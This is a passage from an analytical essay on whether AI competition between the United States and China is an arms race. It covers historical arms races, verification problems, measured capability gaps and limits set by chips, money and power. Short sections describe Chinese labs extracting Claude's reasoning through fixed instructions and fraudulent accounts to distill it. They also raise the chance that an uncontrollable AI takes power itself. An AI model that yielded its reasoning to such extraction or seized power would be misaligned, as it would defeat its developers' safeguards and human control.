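In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, published in Nature, Richardson (1951) counted only three great arms races. Two had ended in the wars of 1914 and 1939, and the third, between the United States and the Soviet Union, was still going on. He thought three cases were too few for statistics, so he added a term for submissiveness to his equations, so that a country facing a much stronger rival might build less rather than more.

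Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) lists thirteen races since 1840. Five led directly to war. The American–Soviet race was still under way, and the others ended with a formal or tacit agreement or with one side giving up. Huntington also separated races in numbers from races in quality. Building more of the same weapon takes an ever larger share of a nation's income, which pushes leaders towards a showdown. A new kind of weapon makes old stockpiles less valuable and brings the rivals back towards equality, so he thought a race in quality was much less likely to end in war. AI development is a race in quality that also consumes rapidly growing quantities of chips and electricity, so it does not fit neatly into either category.

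The Anglo-German naval race ended when Germany gave up. Germany passed its first large naval law in 1898. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much stronger than its predecessors that both countries had to start again, and in 1909 the British government agreed to build eight such ships at once. By 1912 Germany also had to worry about the French and Russian armies, and it began to move money from ships to soldiers. The following year Admiral Tirpitz, who had built the German fleet, accepted a ratio of ten German battleships to sixteen British ones. Britain entered the war in August 1914 with about 20 dreadnoughts to Germany's 13. The naval race had stopped two years earlier, but the rivalry behind it and the arms race on land continued into the war.

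The Washington Naval Treaty, signed by five powers in February 1922, ended a race by agreement. The United States and Japan had been competing to build warships since 1916, and President Wilson had promised that American building would stop once there was a treaty, as the encyclopedia entry *arms race* recounts. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each, and it halted almost all new battleships for ten years. Japan accepted three fifths of the American total partly because the United States and Britain promised not to fortify their bases in the western Pacific, which let Japan feel safe near home with a smaller fleet. The treaty therefore addressed the security dilemma as well as the size of the fleets.

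The treaty's limits on battleships held, but countries began competing in cruisers, which were largely unlimited until a second treaty covered them in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. They had saved a great deal of money over fourteen years but had not removed the reasons for war, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

A country that thinks it is losing an arms race may also fight before its position gets worse. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes Hitler in the summer of 1938 as frustrated by the thought that Germany was losing the arms race, and ready to threaten Czechoslovakia. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, hoped that settling the territorial dispute would halt the race, but the Munich agreement that followed sped it up.

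The American–Soviet race ended without a war between them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates the number of nuclear warheads on each side roughly as follows:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 31,000 | 8,000 |
| 1986 | 23,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025 | 5,200 | 5,500 |

Between 1967 and 1986 the Soviet stockpile grew about fivefold while the American one shrank. Richardson's equations, applied to warhead numbers, cannot easily explain this, but Jervis's account of submarines can, because a country that is sure it can strike back has less need to match its rival's total. American weapons were also becoming more accurate, so the race continued in quality after the United States had stopped racing in numbers. The large cuts came later, with a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, a 1991 treaty that limited long-range weapons, and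 the collapse of the Soviet Union at the end of 1991. Both the treaties and the collapse contributed to the cuts, and it is hard to say how far either would have gone alone.

### Why arms control is rare

Most rivals never agree to limit their arms. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this as a puzzle, because two states that limited their arms equally could keep the same balance of power for less money. They argue that agreements are rare because they need monitoring, which reassures a state that its rival is complying but also shows the rival's enemies where the weapons are and how to destroy them.

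Suppose an inspector must see 60 percent of a country's missile sites to be confident the country is not cheating, and an enemy who knew the location of 80 percent would be tempted to attack. Inspections that cover between 60 and 80 percent of the sites would satisfy both sides. If missiles then become more accurate, so that knowing 50 percent is enough to tempt the attacker, no level of inspection is both revealing enough and safe enough, and the agreement fails even if both governments want it.

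Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the great-power competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. These cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors needed wide access to confirm that the government had given up its banned weapons, but the government feared that this access would help the United States attack it. Battleships were easier to limit by treaty, because nobody can hide one for long and knowing how many a rival has does not make them much easier to sink.

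Inspecting AI development looks more like inspecting Iraq's weapons programs than counting battleships. An inspector who could confirm what a data center was training might also learn how to copy the method or where to aim a cyberattack. This trade-off between verification and security is less severe if inspectors can check compliance without seeing much, and counting chips reveals much less than reading code.

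### Is AI an arms race?

The White House opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, by claiming that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI, which it compared to the space race. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the fullest argument for treating AI as a matter of national survival.

Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the Gulf War. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition's weapons and sensors were some 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead to Iraq's 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to pack decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks the side with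 that lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence by finding submarines that are now too quiet to track.

If Aschenbrenner is right about submarines, the technology would undo the arrangement that Jervis hoped would let nuclear rivals stop counting each other's missiles. AI would then fall in the top left of Jervis's table, and Powell's condition for cooperation, that attacking should bring no advantage, would fail. Aschenbrenner therefore calls a safety treaty with China fanciful. Two governments that took superintelligence seriously would also understand how much a few months' lag could matter, and each would fear that the other was about to break out. He recommends a large American lead, partly because a country two years ahead could spend six months on safety, while a country two months ahead could not.

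In the CEPA essay, James Lewis rejects the comparison with an arms race. He argues that anyone could count battleships or missiles in earlier races, but there is no agreed measure of who leads in AI. He also writes that AI is a software tool "not easily made lethal", that the companies building it want customers, and that nobody spoke of an internet arms race 25 years ago. New America's *AI Competition Is Bigger Than the Military* (2019) objected to the phrase "arms race" before the current boom, arguing that it drew attention to weapons and away from medicine, industry and trade. But it added that economic growth from AI would itself make a state more powerful. This weakens the distinction between economic and military competition, because a government that cares about relative power will also care about a rival's growth.

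Part of Lewis's case is also out of date, because AI has plainly become a military tool in recent wars. In *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which draws on Anthropic's Claude, helped planners choose more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. In tests, a cell of 20 people using Maven matched a cell of 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

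So far, there is no battlefield evidence that a lead of a few months at the frontier is decisive. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites reports that the planners used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model about 20 months old, because certifying a model for secret military work can take more than a year. If so, the armed force with the newest model in its laboratories fought with one that several rivals had long since matched. Graylin concludes that a military advantage lies with whoever can test and deploy systems fastest, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. None of this refutes Aschenbrenner, whose claim is about systems far beyond those used in Iran.

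The label also depends on which countries are competing. For the United States and China, Späth says, AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post", and the best models, the most computing power and the most talented researchers matter to their struggle for global leadership. Other countries can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building frontier models, because free open models have kept catching up with the frontier within months. They cannot be independent, since a few firms control each step in making AI, but they can choose whom to depend on. The Bennett School essay similarly argues that talk of an arms race leads countries other than the United States and China to pick a side, when they would do better to find the weak points in their own supply chains.

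Späth's division is more useful than a single yes-or-no answer. AI competition between Washington and Beijing has the main features of a security contest: two dominant rivals, no authority above them, and a technology whose peaceful and hostile uses are hard to tell apart. A model that finds software flaws for the owner to fix can find the same flaws for an attacker. There is no proof that AI gives attackers the advantage, but the European powers of 1914 acted on a belief in the attacker's advantage without proof.

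### How each contest feeds the other

Graylin describes commercial competition as a repeated stag hunt and military competition as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the same companies and models are involved in both.

Companies speed up the states' race without meaning to. When OpenAI releases a model to take customers from Anthropic, officials in Beijing see American capability grow. In Richardson's terms, the rival's y has gone up, although no one in Washington decided to arm. Chinese companies have the same effect on Washington. According to Graylin, neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before its model became famous in January 2025. He describes Chinese AI companies as competing mainly with each other, though he accepts that the Chinese state can direct them when it believes important national interests are at stake.

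Governments in turn weaken the limits on companies. In the Tullock contest of the previous section, two firms competing for a prize of $100 billion spend $25 billion each. If the government pays half of every research bill, each firm's best choice is to spend $50 billion. Total spending doubles to equal the whole prize, but the firms pay no more than before because taxpayers cover the rest. Adding large military contracts to the prize has a similar effect. How much the firms spend before falling returns stop them then depends on how frightened the government is.

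The firms have reason to encourage that fear. Graylin observes that the strongest believers in a decisive AI lead are the labs and their investors, who stand to gain from public money and light regulation. They warn that China would not slow down, but he replies that China regulates its AI industry heavily and spends a fraction of what the United States does on infrastructure. Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, which may bias him, but anyone can check his claim about who benefits from the argument.

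Export controls on advanced chips are an example of the security dilemma inside a market. American officials present them as protection against a military rival. China sees them as a threat to its supply and has responded by developing its own chips. When Washington later allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips, Beijing made its companies seek approval to buy them, and Graylin reports that remarks by the American commerce secretary suggested that none had been sold. A company interested only in profit would have bought the chips, and a government that feared being a few months behind at the frontier would probably have let it. Beijing seems to have worried more about depending on a rival for years to come. That is also a concern about relative position, but in this case it slowed China's own companies down.

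## Whether one side can win for good

How hard a government races depends partly on what it thinks would happen if it came second. It could probably accept never being more than a few months behind, but coming second would be an irreversible defeat if the leader could make its lead permanent.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, which a group has if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A group can be much stronger than a rival without having this advantage. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but Mateusz, in a 2025 post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, counts all three wars as failures to impose the outcome the United States wanted.

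Mateusz also points out that the case for racing toward such an advantage rests on several claims that its advocates rarely defend separately. An AI that could dominate the world might be possible in principle, but no country might be able to build it in the time available. Even if the United States could, trying might leave it worse off than another policy would, because China would respond.

A leader could try to win for good by pulling so far ahead that nobody could catch up, or by using a temporary lead to stop its rivals from competing.

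### Outrunning everyone else

The usual argument that a leader could outrun everyone else relies on recursive self-improvement. Once an AI can do AI research as well as a laboratory's staff, the laboratory can run many copies of it day and night. The copies build a better AI, which does better research, and the cycle repeats. A laboratory that reaches this point six months before its nearest rival improves its AI faster than the rival can during those months.

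Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a few months at that moment could leave one side with AI far better than people while its rival has AI only about as good as them. He thinks just having the far better systems first might be enough to win, for example if they could shut down the rival's armed forces by hacking.

The same essay gives a strong reason to doubt that the lead would last. Aschenbrenner describes American laboratories as so badly protected that China could steal their methods or a finished model. With a stolen copy of an automated researcher, China could start its own cycle of self-improvement, and if it took fewer precautions, it could finish first. He concludes that the laboratories need much better security, but until they have it, a theft could quickly erase the lead.

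### Technologies without a winner

Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that electricity made Thomas Edison rich but did not change the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has it. Alexander says much the same of cars and computers. He considers nuclear weapons different because a country either has them or does not, and in 1945 America's enemies had only ordinary bombs. Stealth bombers are the more common case, since a country without them has slightly worse planes. Writing before GPT-5, Alexander thought that a country two years behind in AI would have slightly worse AI, unless some threshold set off very rapid self-improvement. He doubted that it would, because computing power often limits progress.

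His examples show that a technology can spread without anyone winning the race for it, but not that a lead is harmless while it lasts. The coalition that beat Iraq in 1991 was ahead only in ordinary military technology, but it was decades ahead. The size of a lead therefore matters as much as whether the technology eventually spreads.

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI leads stay small because knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Meta's open Llama models, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done so well. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills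 that people learn on the job. By that reasoning, a lead in making AI chips should last longer than a lead in AI models.

### A model of the gap

A simple model shows what a permanent lead would require. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are convenient rather than measured. Let G be the leader's lead, counted in months of progress at today's pace. The leader's greater resources add 6 months to the lead each year. The follower closes the gap at a rate of 1 a year, which means that it catches up faster when it is further behind and has more to copy. When it is 12 months behind, it closes the gap at 12 months a year, and when it is 3 months behind, at 3 months a year. So:

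dG/dt = 6 − G

The gap settles at 6 months. A 12-month lead shrinks to 6 months, and a 3-month lead grows to 6. Racing harder widens the gap, but only to a new level. If the leader gained 12 months a year, the gap would settle at 12 months.

Now suppose that a better AI also speeds up the leader's research, so the lead adds to itself at some rate s:

dG/dt = 6 + sG − G

If s is below 1, the gap still settles, at 6/(1 − s) months. If s is 1 or more, it never does. Starting from a lead of 6 months, the gap in months develops like this:

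| Years from now | No self-improvement | s = 0.5 | s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8.4 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 9.8 | 24 |
| 5 | 6 | 11.5 | 68 |
| 10 | 6 | 12 | 236 |

In the last column, the leader is almost 20 years ahead after a decade. One side can win for good only if being ahead extends its lead faster than rivals can shrink it by copying.

Faster AI research alone does not meet that condition. If the follower gets the same research tools a few months later, its own work speeds up too, and s may stay low. Arbel and Tokson, who doubt that the gains would compound, expect competitors to catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. The leader can also change the outcome by leaking less. With s at 0.5, the gap settles if the follower's rate is 1. If better security cut that rate to 0.4, the gap would grow forever.

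### How large the leads are

The leading American companies are close together. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 the same month, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 152 in December. The margins of error overlap. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the 4-point spread amounts to roughly three and a half months of progress. The best Chinese model in the same data scored 145, about seven and a half months behind Gemini. The gap has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14.

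Most 2026 estimates put Chinese AI models four to eight months behind American ones. In the spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model, which Beijing-based Z.ai released in June, with GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put open models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability alone for a later Z.ai model.

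Some reports make the gap look far smaller. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) described a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which it had shrunk from 15 percent to 3 percent within the year. Percentages can mislead because strong models are close to full marks on many tests, which leaves little room for a better model to show it. CAISI's percentage scores for GLM-5.2 and two American models make this plain:

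| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 98.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The Chinese model matches the American models on mathematics but scores about half as much or less on the harder practical tasks. Each of the two American companies outscores the other in some rows.

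Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. It found that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but such trends are hard to extend. Mozilla campaigns for open models, though its estimate is close to the four-month average Epoch AI found for the first months of the year.

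By November, however, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months, because Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American companies had made their models harder to copy. On another index, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, although the index's methods had recently changed.

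So far the gap has moved up and down without settling into either trend, as it would in the stable version of the model. But these figures may understate the American lead for two reasons. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) adds about two months because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Models also improve more in a month than they used to. In July, the blogger Zvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a smaller gap than before, but added that "the months are denser now". A seven-month gap equals about 8 index points at 14 points a year, but 3.5 at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without reasoning.

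### How followers catch up

DeepSeek's R1, which came out 130 days after OpenAI's first reasoning models, is the best-known case of a lead shrinking as knowledge spread to rivals. R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137 for o1-mini, one of those first models, and 143 for the full version of o1, which had come out five weeks before R1. Arbel and Tokson think o1 both showed that the approach worked and changed the nature of the contest. Until then, the American lead had depended heavily on having more chips and data. After o1, the contest shifted to methods, where Chinese researchers could come up with their own ideas.

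Followers can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Companies use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with Claude over three months to Alibaba alone. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude set out its reasoning before answering, and they used the results to train the company's Qwen models. Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers'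 questions to Claude and showed them the replies as if they came from its Kimi model.

Anthropic is not a neutral source, and several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their progress. But the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of the same practice two days before Anthropic's September report.

The number of exchanges does not show how much the copying helped. ChinaTalk describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that starts from computing power. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch AI measures. ChinaTalk thinks followers gain somewhat more than this, because they have other advantages too. For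 example, a company that waits a few months can buy the same training data for much less and read about methods others have already tested.

The estimate also suggests that money alone would not buy a permanent lead. Going from twice the follower's computing power to sixteen times takes three doublings, so if each doubling extends the lead equally, it adds a little over three months. A two-year lead from computing power would then take roughly 170 times as much as the follower has, even if the follower copied nothing.

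Less know-how seems to leak through hiring than people often suppose. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 of them still did in 2025.

The leaders have begun to close the other leaks. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic believes its defenses have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Infobae reports that Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, found its defenses too strong and turned to an older one. But a model that writes software for a customer has to show the customer the code and many of the steps it took, and a rival can train on those. Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways around its new safeguards.

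### Whether AI can feed its own lead

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, reviewed the evidence on automated AI research in August 2026. They divide the work into writing software and deciding which experiments to run. In software, the length of the tasks that models can complete had been doubling about every seven months, and Anthropic's models beat people at speeding up AI training when both had the same amount of time.

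There was less evidence on choosing experiments, but it pointed the same way. Anthropic gave its models an open problem in AI safety and let them propose and test their own ideas. The models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar five to seven days. OpenAI was aiming for a true automated researcher by March 2028, and the research group METR predicted in a simple forecast that AI would do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

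Even so, Fist and Khan found it unclear how much all this was speeding up progress. Faster researchers may have to wait for chips to run their experiments. New ideas may get harder to find, and AI's skill at problems with checkable answers may not carry over to messier work. If so, AI could take over most research tasks while capabilities kept growing at about the current rate. They added that a sharp acceleration becomes more likely as companies approach full automation.

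For the race to have a finish line, the leader's research would also have to speed up more than its followers' research. ChinaTalk thinks that Chinese companies have copied the most, and come closest to the frontier, in software agents, the skill that AI research needs most. If that is right, followers will be able to automate their research soon after the leaders do. CAISI's results suggest a wider gap. GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as the American models on CAISI's test of rewriting programs, which is private, so the model cannot have trained on the answers.

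The gap has not grown year after year since 2023, as it would have if a lead already added to itself faster than it eroded. But people did most of the research in those years. Once AI does most of it, the rate s could pass the follower's rate quite suddenly, and the past gap would give little warning.

### What winning would take

If rivals keep catching up, a country could win for good only by acting during the months or years when it was ahead. Arbel and Tokson say it would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it forever, or threaten it with annihilation until it accepted permanent submission. They doubt that the officials who talk about winning have any of this in mind.

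Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could defeat the rival's nuclear weapons by finding its submarines, sending in tiny drones to sabotage the weapons before anyone could fire them, and using robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. Arbel and Tokson reply that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so hacking could not easily disable them.

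Neither side of this debate can prove its case, because the machines in question do not exist, but the attacker has a harder task than the defender. If the rival has 500 warheads and the attack stops 99 percent of them, five still get through, enough to destroy several cities. The attacker would also need to trust a system that it had never used against a real arsenal, and a rival that saw the attack coming might sabotage the system first.

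The leader would also have to be willing to use its advantage. Mateusz notes that the United States had a large nuclear lead over the Soviet Union in the 1950s but did not attack Moscow to preserve it. It did not attack North Korea in the early 2000s either. He considers this significant evidence that the United States would not attack China to protect a lead in AI, and argues that it is pointless to race for an advantage one would never use.

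Amodei suggests a way to use a lead without a war. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Mateusz quotes, a coalition of democracies would gain military superiority through AI, cut its adversaries off from advanced chips and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. In time, even the adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to compete. The plan has a clearer ending than most, but it works only if the lead lasts until the remaining adversaries accept. Mateusz expects the time available to be short, because China is unlikely to depend on foreign chips forever.

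A sudden leap in capability could give one side a much bigger advantage, but it would also make the AI harder to control. Alexander says that everyone he knows who expects AI to become vastly superhuman within days also expects disaster, because its makers would have no time to find and fix its faults. The conditions that most favor a permanent win are therefore the ones in which the winner is least likely to be a government. An AI could also do enormous damage, or even take power itself, without being reliable enough to secure victory for the country that built it.

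Qian recently asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could risk slowing down. None had a clear answer, and she concluded from the policies they favored that they wanted the largest lead possible. If the gap tends to settle at a few months, a government with that goal will never feel far enough ahead to stop.

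## Limits of money, chips and electricity

A government that never feels far enough ahead to stop may still run short of the resources AI development needs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power behind leading training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so a leading run takes up twice as large a share of new supply each year. If a leading run took 1 percent of that supply now, one in five years would take 32 percent. These trends cannot both last, and money, electricity and data are also limited.

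### Diminishing returns

Models improve fairly predictably as computing power increases, a relationship researchers call a scaling law. Each time developers want to cut errors by the same percentage, they must multiply computing power by the same factor. If ten times as much computing power removed 10 percent of a model's errors, a model that made 100 errors would make 90 after the first tenfold increase, 81 after the second and about 73 after the third, when it would be using a thousand times the original computing power. Halving the errors would take almost four million times as much.

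Each year, the cost of a leading training run has multiplied by 3.5 and the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points. If a run costs $500 million today, then at these rates a run that scores 14 points higher would cost $1.75 billion, one that scores 28 points higher would cost $6.1 billion, and one that scores 42 points higher would cost $21 billion. More computing power alone would raise the score by less, because part of the gain comes from better methods.

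A developer may still profit from each step if customers pay enough for it. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models the point at which energy costs stop a developer. A system of capability x needs energy in proportion to x^(1+α), where α measures how steeply the requirement rises. Suppose α is 0.5 and what customers will pay rises with the square of capability. Doubling capability then makes a system worth four times as much for 2.8 times the energy, so the developer builds the most capable system it can. If α is 2, doubling capability takes eight times the energy, and the developer stops once the next step would cost more than it earns. Gui and Dai think the first case may describe today's frontier.

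### When a training run would cost 1 percent of output

*The price of the frontier* (Poleg), which uses Epoch AI's data to July 2026, puts the cost of the most expensive training run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars. Starting from a round $500 million and growing 3.5-fold a year, the cost would reach $320 billion, or 1 percent of current annual American output, in a little over five years. If output grows by 2.5 percent a year in the meantime, the cost would pass 1 percent in the autumn of 2031.

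An earlier Epoch AI study of 45 leading models found that costs were growing 2.4-fold a year, which would put the date in early 2034. All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars at today's prices.

| Middle of | Cost growing 3.5-fold a year | Cost growing 2.4-fold a year | 1 percent of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 320 |
| 2028 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 336 |
| 2030 | 75 | 17 | 353 |
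| 2031 | 263 | 40 | 362 |
| 2032 | 919 | 96 | 371 |
| 2034 | 11,260 | 550 | 390 |

The starting figure matters much less than the growth rate. Starting from $1 billion moves the first date about half a year earlier. The faster trend will almost certainly break before 2034, when a single training run would cost more than a quarter of the country's GDP.

Developers also need computing power for experiments and for serving customers, so their total spending will reach 1 percent of American output much sooner. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that spending is quadrupling every year. At that rate, Anthropic's spending alone would pass 1 percent in early 2028.

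### Money

In a Tullock contest, there is a limit to how much firms want to spend, but they can run out of cash before they reach it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for many of the data centers that AI developers use. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by the four companies in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks that $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

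In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle was growing by 70 percent a year, while cash from their operations was growing by 23 percent. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than their businesses brought in. Epoch AI had expected Google to reach that point in early 2027 and Meta later that year, though a European fine and a large purchase of inventory for chip sales also reduced Google's cash. Further growth in spending therefore depends increasingly on borrowing and selling shares.

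In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* argued that lenders would provide enough money, using Anthropic as a test case. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, yet lenders put up nearly all of the money. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose raised $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments go to the lenders. Broadcom, which benefits when Google's chips sell, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying.

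Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75 percent interest. The remaining $4.5 billion, which has no such guarantee and ranks last for repayment, pays 8.5 percent. Lenders were willing to take on Anthropic's risk directly, but they lent far more when an established supplier shared it.

### Chips and memory

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024), Sevilla and colleagues forecast that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. They identified four possible obstacles: electricity, chip manufacturing, data, and the delay as signals pass through larger systems. The largest known run since then, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, one four-hundredth of the 2030 figure.

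Grok 4 was still the largest known training run a year after its release, although a much larger one would have been expected by then if growth had continued at fivefold a year. Companies may have trained larger models without saying so. Even if they have not, the largest run would need to grow 3.8-fold a year from July 2026 to reach the forecast by the end of 2030, which is slower than the trend since 2020.

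A shortage of chips does not explain why no training run larger than Grok 4's is known. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a third of that speed, the whole site could repeat Grok 4's training in about 12 days. But a run of the size forecast for 2030 would need far more computing power. Meta expects its Hyperion data center to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, and the 2030 run would occupy seven data centers of that size for nine months.

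Epoch AI estimates that a training run can usefully last at most about nine months, and expects the longest runs to reach that limit in about 2027. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Once that stops, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. The leading developers can still do so for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together were probably using less than half. A company with an eighth of the total can grow at most eightfold before it has to wait for new supply.

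The supply of new AI chips depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory accounted for 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components in spring 2026, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Three companies supply most of the world's memory chips, according to NewKerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026) reported that heavy demand from data centers had caused a memory shortage by April and raised prices sharply. The shortage affects how fast supply grows more than whether it grows. Epoch AI calculates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading model at the same time.

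### Electricity and building sites

The International Energy Agency, whose figures Gui and Dai cite, estimates that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total. The agency expected their electricity use to more than double by 2030.

Spending since then suggests consumption could rise faster. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip. At that price, the $720 billion the four big companies plan to spend in 2026 would buy about 19 gigawatts, which would use 166 terawatt-hours a year running constantly at full power. Two and a half years of such spending would double the 2024 total. The real increase will be smaller, because some of the money goes to other things and data centers do not always run at full power.

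The world has enough fuel to power AI data centers, but a developer needs a large power supply at a particular site, a grid connection and permits. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build. According to iNews24's *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, a regulatory research firm counted at least 47 large American data center projects that were delayed, withdrawn or refused during the year. Power and permit problems delayed some sites for Stargate, the program run by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

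A project in Vineland, New Jersey, shows how this happens. *Nebius Plans $45 Billion AI Infrastructure Spending Despite Microsoft Project Delays* (Jolyen, 2026) reports that Nebius, which rents out AI computing, will deliver by the end of 2026 just over half of the capacity Microsoft ordered. The site's operator stopped using temporary generators earlier than planned, before it had finished switching to fuel cells. New Jersey had also fined it $1.1 million for running gas generators without permits, and neighbors were suing over the noise.

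Voters may tighten this limit. Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas in November, had pledged to ban new data center approvals until the state passed protections, according to Business Today's *Wall Street bleeds*. Texas has 27 percent of planned American data center capacity.

### Training data

Developers usually increase a language model's size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. A fivefold increase in computing power then requires about 2.2 times as much text, but people do not write 2.2 times as much each year. Developers who relied only on human writing would therefore run short of text early.

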